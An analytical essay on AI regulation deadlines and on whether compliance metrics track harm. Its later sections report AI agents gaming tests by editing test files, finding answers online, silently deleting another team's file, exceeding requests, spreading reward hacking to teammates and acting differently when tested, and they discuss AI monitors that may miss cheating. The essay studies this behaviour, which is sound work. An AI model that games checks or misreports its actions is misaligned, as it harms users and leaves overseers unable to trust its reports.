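A vendor that first sells a CV-screening tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same tool for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, while a rival that launches an identical tool in January 2028 has to meet them first. The exemption covers later copies if the first one was sold lawfully before the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), but private employers' tools have no such end date.

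This could discourage repairs. If a vendor finds that its tool underrates older applicants, fixing it could count as a significant change and trigger the full set of duties. The problem may be small, since vendors update AI products often and many exemptions will probably end within a year or two. But nobody yet knows how regulators will decide which updates are significant.

Lawmakers did reject one Commission proposal that would have made compliance with the Act harder to check. A company can decide that its system is exempt from the high-risk rules even though it belongs to a listed category, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission wanted to stop requiring such companies to register the system in a public EU database. Parliament and the member states kept a simpler version of the requirement, Cooley reported. The company must also document its reasons,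 and authorities can ask to see them. New York employers who decide that the hiring law doesn't cover them leave no such record.

### What companies learn from a moved date

A company that prepared for the August 2026 deadline spent money that a rival who waited did not. Some of that spending is still useful, such as the work of listing the AI systems the company runs, but work that depended on the missing standards may need redoing. The people who argued for early preparation also lose some influence. A compliance manager who got two extra staff by pointing to August 2026 has to explain to the finance director why December 2027 is different.

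Whether the next company should wait depends on how likely another delay is and what lateness would cost. Suppose early preparation wastes €400,000 if the date moves, because the company has to redo the work, while being unprepared costs €1 million in rushed work and lost sales if the date holds. If *q* is the chance of another delay, early preparation pays when

(1 − *q*) × €1,000,000 > *q* × €400,000, or *q* < 71%

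In an invented example, a company that thought a delay was 10% likely when asked before 2026 might now think it 50% likely, and it should still prepare early. But if the company also expects regulators to be lenient, and being unprepared would cost it only €300,000, early preparation is worthwhile only when the chance of a delay is below 43%. At 50%, it should wait. A postponement therefore weakens a deadline most when companies already expect lenient enforcement.

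Cooley advises clients to keep preparing. A law firm earns money from preparation, but the advice also matches the first calculation.

The new date depends on many of the same public bodies. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on how the high-risk rules fit with existing product law, and until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring systems after sale. The second deadline is three months before the rules for stand-alone systems begin. If the standards or this guidance slip again, companies will have good reason to expect another delay, although lawmakers would have to pass another regulation to grant it.

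The 2026 regulation weakened a duty that was already in force. From February 2025, companies had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to use it. They now only have to take measures to support that understanding, and need not guarantee any particular level. A company that tests its staff and retrains those who fail does more than the law requires.

### Colorado's repeal

Colorado's legislature postponed its original AI act from February 2026 to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, then challenged the act in federal court. On 24 April 2026 the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, the first time the federal government had tried to strike down a state AI law. Three days later a judge agreed to a joint request to suspend enforcement, LawFuel reported. A bill to replace the act passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate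 34 to 1, and the governor signed it on 14 May.

In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could still delay the new law beyond its start date of 1 January 2027.

Colorado's replacement law drops the original act's yearly impact assessments and its duty of reasonable care to protect people from discrimination, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The remaining duties carry penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Companies have less paperwork, but the state gave up the duty most closely connected to harm. Under the original act, a company that completed all its paperwork might still have been liable for failing to take reasonable care. Existing discrimination law still applies, and the new right to human review could help people whom the assessments would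 not have helped.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change partly to worries about overregulation, and cites the EU's agreement to delay its own act as one sign of them. The EU reached that agreement in the same month as Colorado's governor signed the new law, so it can hardly have prompted the legislative committee that recommended the changes. The European Commission's proposal for the delay, made the previous November, may have influenced the committee and made Colorado's own delay easier to defend.

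### Which dates held

The AI deadlines that held all apply to a small number of large developers. They also mostly let each developer write its own safety rules, so nobody had to wait for a standard.

| Duty | Original date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks promised in Seoul (voluntary) | February 2025 | 12 of 20 companies published one |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Started on time; enforcement began a year later |
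| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Started on time |
| Colorado's first AI act | February 2026 | Moved to June 2026, then repealed |
| EU rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | Moved by 16 months |
| EU rules for high-risk AI inside products | 2 August 2027 | Moved by 12 months |

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised governments they would each publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more signed later. The only consequence for a company that broke the promise would be bad publicity. Twelve of the 20 had published a document by about the deadline, though xAI's was only a draft.

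That is 60%, slightly better than the half of US agencies that published their AI plans on time under a binding memo. The comparison favors the companies, because they had volunteered and several had written frameworks before Seoul. Still, it suggests that a public deadline can get companies to publish documents even when it isn't legally binding.

The documents were thin. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from older safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice from every other framework would still have reached only 52%. Most companies had not said in numbers how much risk they would accept, or at what point they would stop developing a model. The lack of a stopping point is the more serious gap, since the companies had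 promised in Seoul to set out the risks they would treat as intolerable.

The criteria are demanding for such a young industry, and a low score doesn't prove careless work. The researchers scored what companies wrote, so a developer with good tests but a short document would do badly. A high score would have been equally weak evidence of what the developer does.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, began to apply on 2 August 2025. Developers must document their models, and developers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce risks to society. About three weeks earlier, experts appointed by the Commission had finished a voluntary code of practice that shows one way to comply. By the deadline, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral had signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter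 on safety and security.

Companies that sign the code can point to it when regulators ask how they comply, but they aren't presumed to have complied, as they would be if they followed an official standard. Meta, which did not sign, still has to obey the law and find another way to show that it does.

The Commission's AI Office could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026, so for the first year they applied without any penalty. There seem to have been no fines in the four months since, but investigations can take longer than that, so the lack of fines is weak evidence of whether companies comply.

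Outsiders can see which companies signed the code, but they can check much less of what those companies did as a result. Companies send their safety frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, and the code asks them to publish summaries only where this would help manage the risks. Confidential reports may be franker than public ones, but they leave the public relying on a regulator with little track record.

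### California's first year

According to the website TensorFeed, Anthropic published the safety framework required by California's SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, and in May 2026 OpenAI published a framework written for such laws. OpenAI already had a public safety framework in January 2026, so it wasn't necessarily late.

TensorFeed reports that both companies now keep two documents, a voluntary policy they can revise freely and another written to satisfy the law. This is a sensible way to avoid confusion, but it also lets a company put its ambitious promises in the document that no regulator can enforce. If SB 53 pushes developers to promise less, comparing the two documents line by line would show it.

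The first public accusation came within six weeks of the law taking effect. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had classed the model as one that could help cause serious cyber harm, and its framework required special safeguards for such models. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework required them only for models that could also work alone for long periods.

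The dispute shows a weakness in letting developers write the rules they must follow. A company can draft an ambiguous sentence and then argue for the reading that suits it. But SB 53 lets the Midas Project ask the attorney general to rule on what OpenAI's promise meant, when otherwise it could only have accused the company of breaking it.

An incident that summer tested the law's coverage. In August, California's justice department opened a formal investigation into what it calls the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models. In late September it served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply to the OpenAI hack. Scott Wiener,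 the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that it had been a mistake not to cover such cases. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill in 2024.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, so a hack that injures nobody is unlikely to qualify. A developer could therefore obey SB 53 while its models broke into other companies' systems. The investigation shows that California can pursue such cases without the new law. By early December 2026, the state did not seem to have announced any penalty under SB 53.

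Other states have copied California's approach before anyone knows how well it works. New York and Illinois have passed laws that also rely on published frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from AEI, a conservative think tank. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI rules well beyond the state.

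### An outside check of Anthropic's risk reports

Few outsiders have been able to compare a developer's public document with the evidence behind it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has done so several times with Anthropic, which publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. One of those risks is that AI could speed up AI research so much that safety work can't keep pace.

In its first check in 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February report, which had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic planned changes, and METR (2026) said in May that it expected the public report to reflect them. The conclusion could still be true, but the review showed readers how far they could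 rely on the argument for it.

The August report raised a harder problem because its key claim depended on a speed-up very close to a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The threshold is the point at which AI has doubled the speed of progress, so that one year brings as much as two years would have before. The public report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR could read, gave a central estimate just below two and added that it was plausible the company had already passed the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97.

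The phrase "less than 2" covers very different rates of progress. A company moving 1.1 times as fast as before would need nearly 22 months to make two years' worth of progress (24 ÷ 1.1), while one moving 1.97 times as fast would need a year and less than six days. Anthropic had a case for its wording, since it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But a reader of the public report could not have known how close the figure was to 2.

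In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. But they thought the public report understated the speed-up, and that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

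Anthropic's statements changed quickly that autumn. While preparing to go public, the company twice revised the warnings to investors in its prospectus.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August | The public risk report puts the speed-up below 2 |
| 26 October | The prospectus warns that Anthropic might not identify a big acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | Anthropic adds that this has already happened, and that it may soon meet the threshold |
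| 5 November | METR publishes its review |
| 9 November | Anthropic reports that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not itself meet the threshold, though it is uncertain |
| 10 November | The prospectus states that Anthropic has met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall progress |

The dates don't establish that METR caused the reversal. Three days before METR published, Anthropic admitted that it had failed to spot an acceleration. METR had been examining the company's data since 12 August, so its questions may have influenced the company before it published. Investors can also sue over a misleading prospectus, which gave Anthropic another reason to be candid. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models, whereas METR's dispute with the August report was about July.

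At this threshold, Anthropic's policy calls for recording critical development work and using AI to look for security threats and concerning behaviour by both staff and AI systems. Anthropic also plans more systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended. Whether it carries out those plans matters more than when it declared the threshold met. In November, the company said it was still evaluating the implications.

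METR's review was a much better check than reading the public report, but Anthropic, the company under review, controlled the evidence. METR could publish its main conclusions in its broader *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions existed. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

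The terms vary between reviews. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of a lighter review, which covered another section of the August report, on models acting against their developers' intentions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. An unused veto can still affect what reviewers write, since they know about it at the time.

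The check was also slow. METR published its view of the July models 113 days after the date it applied to. At twice the earlier pace, AI progress over those 113 days equals about seven and a half months of progress at the old rate, and Anthropic had a newer model ready within days. Part of the delay was unavoidable because METR needed weeks with the data.

No law seems to have required any of this. Anthropic writes its risk reports under its voluntary policy, and SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluators but not to hire any. Because most of the data is secret, a second evaluator would find it hard to repeat METR's calculations as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the chimney tests. Developers could give a regulator the unredacted evidence without exposing it to competitors, but California's developers send the state only summaries of their risk assessments.

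## Tests of whether AI compliance metrics track harm

METR and Anthropic disagreed about how to report a single number. Even an honestly reported number helps a regulator only if it gets worse when harm rises and better when harm falls.

### A perfect ratio from a useless tool

New York City's hiring law requires employers to publish impact ratios calculated by an auditor. A tool that picks applicants at random has a ratio close to 1, and so does a tool that judges men carefully and guesses about women. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group would do the job well. Three different tools that each select 40 men and 40 women would all have an impact ratio of 1, even if they differ in how many of the people they select would do the job well.

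| Tool | Impact ratio | Good men selected | Good women selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks everyone at random | 1.0 | 20 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Judges men well, picks women at random | 1.0 | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Judges everyone well | 1.0 | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) sets this ratio beside a measure called the equal opportunity difference, which counts only the applicants who deserved to be selected:

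equal opportunity difference = share of good women selected − share of good men selected

For the second tool the difference is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, a large gap that the ratio does not show. The difference is 0 for both the random tool and the best tool. To tell them apart, an auditor has to check how many of the people selected can do the job, which is 40 of 80 for the random tool and all 80 for the best one.

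These better measures need data on who would have done the job well, including applicants the tool rejected. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino understand why the city chose a ratio that doesn't need such data, but they call it limited and misleading as a test of a system's fairness.

The ratio can also change while the tool stays the same. If 20 men and 20 women apply and the tool gives each a 50% chance of being selected, the ratio will fall below the usual warning level of 0.8 about 46% of the time. With thousands of applicants, chance can't explain a ratio of 0.5, so a low ratio in a large sample deserves an investigation, though the tool may not be at fault. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) found gaps in how a language model rated applicants, but the ratios alone could not show whether the model was biased or the groups of applicants differed.

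### Gaps that cancel out

An auditor can hide a large gap by adding up data from different employers, without making any error in the arithmetic.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Employer B | 30 of 100 | 54 of 100 | 0.56 |
| Both together | 90 of 200 | 84 of 200 | 0.93 |

Women who apply to employer A have half the chance that men have, and men who apply to employer B are at almost as great a disadvantage, but the pooled ratio of 0.93 hides both gaps. Pooling can also show a gap where none exists. For example, one job might take 60% of its applicants and another 20%, with the same rates for men and women. If 80 men and 20 women apply for the first job, and 20 men and 80 women apply for the second, the pooled ratio for women is 0.54.

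A selection ratio pooled across jobs can hide disparities within individual jobs. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4.2 million applications that went through pymetrics, a company whose software scores people on how they play online games. Across all jobs, the software recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But in 10.6% of the jobs with enough data, the ratio for Black applicants was both below 0.8 and statistically significant. Those jobs received about a quarter of the applications from Black applicants. If the software had recommended those applications at the same rate as the most favoured group's, another 11,513 would have passed.

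Most applicants did not state their race, and the researchers left out jobs with fewer than 30 applicants who did, so they think they undercounted. They also could not tell whether the rejected applicants would have been good at the work. They propose that auditors calculate the ratio for each job. New York City lets a vendor pool data from several employers, and the city's worked example seems to merge them. Auditing each job separately can produce more false alarms because the samples are smaller. The share of jobs with a gap was 17.6% before the researchers corrected for running hundreds of tests.

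### Choosing the data, the cut-off and the model

An employer can get a better fairness score without treating anyone better if its auditor leaves out unfavorable data. New York's rules let an auditor exclude some past data, such as a particular period, as long as the published summary discloses the exclusion, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Readers of the summary then know that data is missing but not how it would have affected the score.

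The choice of cut-off also affects whether an audit detects bias. Many tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no, and for these the city compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) tested this measure in *Local Law 144*, using invented examples and real recruitment data, and found that it can miss bias. They work for Holistic AI, a company with a commercial interest in better audits, but simple arithmetic shows the problem. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 2 ÷ 18, or 0.11.

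Passing the test before launch doesn't guarantee fair results in use either. Pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model, and an earlier study that it paid for confirmed that the company had trained seven models under a constraint against unequal selection rates. Some of its models still produced large gaps once real people applied, perhaps because the applicants differed from the people in the training data. These studies show how easily a tool can pass without being fair, but not how often anyone arranges this on purpose.

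### Safety scores that follow general ability

Developers of large AI models publish a different kind of metric, scores on standard sets of safety questions called benchmarks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether these scores measure safety or only general capability. They combined the results of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning, into one capability score per model. Then they compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

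| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite trick prompts | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not just agreeing with the user | −67% |
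| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, American students' maths scores on the two main college entrance exams correlate at about 82%. Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the benchmarks mostly followed models' general ability. A developer that trained a bigger model and did no safety work would probably improve on the first three rows, and could truthfully advertise the gains as progress on safety. The bigger model's answers would also flatter users more, and it would contain more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

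One of the study's findings concerns calibration, meaning whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 if it was right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. A model that is right 90% of the time but always claims to be 99% sure scores about 0.10, which is better than the 0.24 scored by a perfectly calibrated model that is right 60% of the time and always claims to be 60% sure.

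Honest model: 0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24

Overconfident model: 0.9 × (0.99 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.99 − 0)² ≈ 0.10

The overconfident model makes ten times as many mistakes as its stated confidence implies, but it gets the better Brier score because it is more accurate. A measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy would give 0 for the calibrated model and 0.09 for the overconfident one. In the study, the Brier score had a 95% correlation with accuracy among chat models, while the gap measure had a 20% correlation.

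A high correlation makes a rising benchmark score weak evidence that anyone worked on safety. The benchmark still has some value, since a model that knows more probably does repeat fewer myths. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact correlations are out of date.

Researchers have since paid more attention to what models do. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave AI agents programming tasks that were easy to cheat on, for example by editing the file that contains the tests, and compared three ways of detecting the cheating with human review. An AI judge was highly effective in clear cases. NIST, the US standards agency, read agents' logs on 40 cybersecurity tasks and found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved a task by finding a solution online. These would have counted as successes in a score based only on whether the task was solved. Models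 may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, which would make any score less reliable.

### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes a more direct measure of conduct. It gives AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in shared storage. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

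The rates among 20 models ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A customer who lets an agent work unsupervised would want to know the agent's rate. The measure is also harder to improve with paperwork, since a developer has to change the agent's behaviour, at least on tasks like these.

A regulator would need several more things before writing such a rate into a rule, the first being a more precise estimate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but Faisal reports an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%, so a regulator could not tell whether the model met a 5% limit. Narrowing the range to about one percentage point either side would take about 1,500 independent runs (0.04 × 0.96 × (1.96 ÷ 0.01)² ≈ 1,475), and more if runs of the same scenario tend to give similar results.

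The cheating rate depends on the test as well as the model. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that simple changes to the test environment cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8% with the same models. Models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. A developer allowed to design its own test could therefore meet nearly any limit on cheating by closing loopholes in the test or choosing easy tasks.

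Agents often work in teams, where a score from testing one agent alone may mean little. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with 20,111 agents and found that those that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated.

Different testers may also rank developers differently. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute used an AI monitor to search logs for cheating, which it defined as going outside the scope of a task or breaking an explicit rule. It warned that the monitor may miss some cases. On the institute's cybersecurity tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Gray Swan's newer results rank OpenAI's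 best model ahead of Anthropic's. Both results may be right because the models and tasks were different, but a regulator would have to decide which tasks count.

The most important missing test is a comparison of compliance metrics with harm in real use, and nobody seems to have published one. Some relevant data is starting to appear. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user complaints, 121 of which its AI classifier rated severe. Only 6% concern cheating as such, while 43% concern agents that did more than anyone asked. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they can't be compared between models without usage figures. A model that misbehaves in 1% of 10 million tasks causes 100,000 incidents, twice as many as one that misbehaves in half of 100,000 tasks. Developers know how many tasks their agents handle, and a regulator given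 those figures could check whether models that misbehave less in tests also misbehave less in real use.

Who runs the test also matters. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its own public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private tests to AI developers and is working on twelve more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, calls for evaluators working inside AI companies to have no other significant business with them. Gray Swan's tracker isn't that kind of evaluation, but a regulator might reasonably want the same condition. The regulator might also want stricter conditions, because *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the forum's own detailed standard overlooks pending job offers and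 cannot stop evaluators from worrying that a harsh report will lose them access next time.

### Metrics that are hard to satisfy on paper

Companies find it much harder to satisfy a metric only on paper when outsiders can run the test without permission. Bommasani and colleagues note that in the largest study of this kind in US hiring, researchers sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 big companies and recorded which ones got a reply. The companies could not choose the data or the cut-off. Such a study covers the whole first stage of hiring, including decisions made by people, so it won't show whether the software is at fault, but an applicant may not care whether software or a person rejected her.

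Changing the test over time also helps. In the 2024 safety study, scores on a fixed set of trick questions had an 82% correlation with general ability, while scores against attacks that search for new wording each time had a correlation of −28%. More capable models mostly handled the fixed questions but still failed against the new attacks. Gray Swan gets new attacks by paying members of the public to break models in contests. It keeps its benchmark questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating the test. Publishing old questions once new ones replace them would be a reasonable compromise, and running both sets on the same models for one round would keep scores comparable over time.

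A metric that samples real use is harder to prepare for than a test on chosen cases, but it requires someone to hand over the records. Pymetrics did so voluntarily, with no right to edit or block the results. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access, as the EU does for the largest online platforms. Longstanding US employment guidelines, reprinted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), let federal agencies infer that an employer's hiring process is to blame if it employs unusually few people from some group and has kept no records of selection rates. Employers therefore gain little by not keeping records, though a 2025 executive order has put the legal theory behind the guidelines in doubt.
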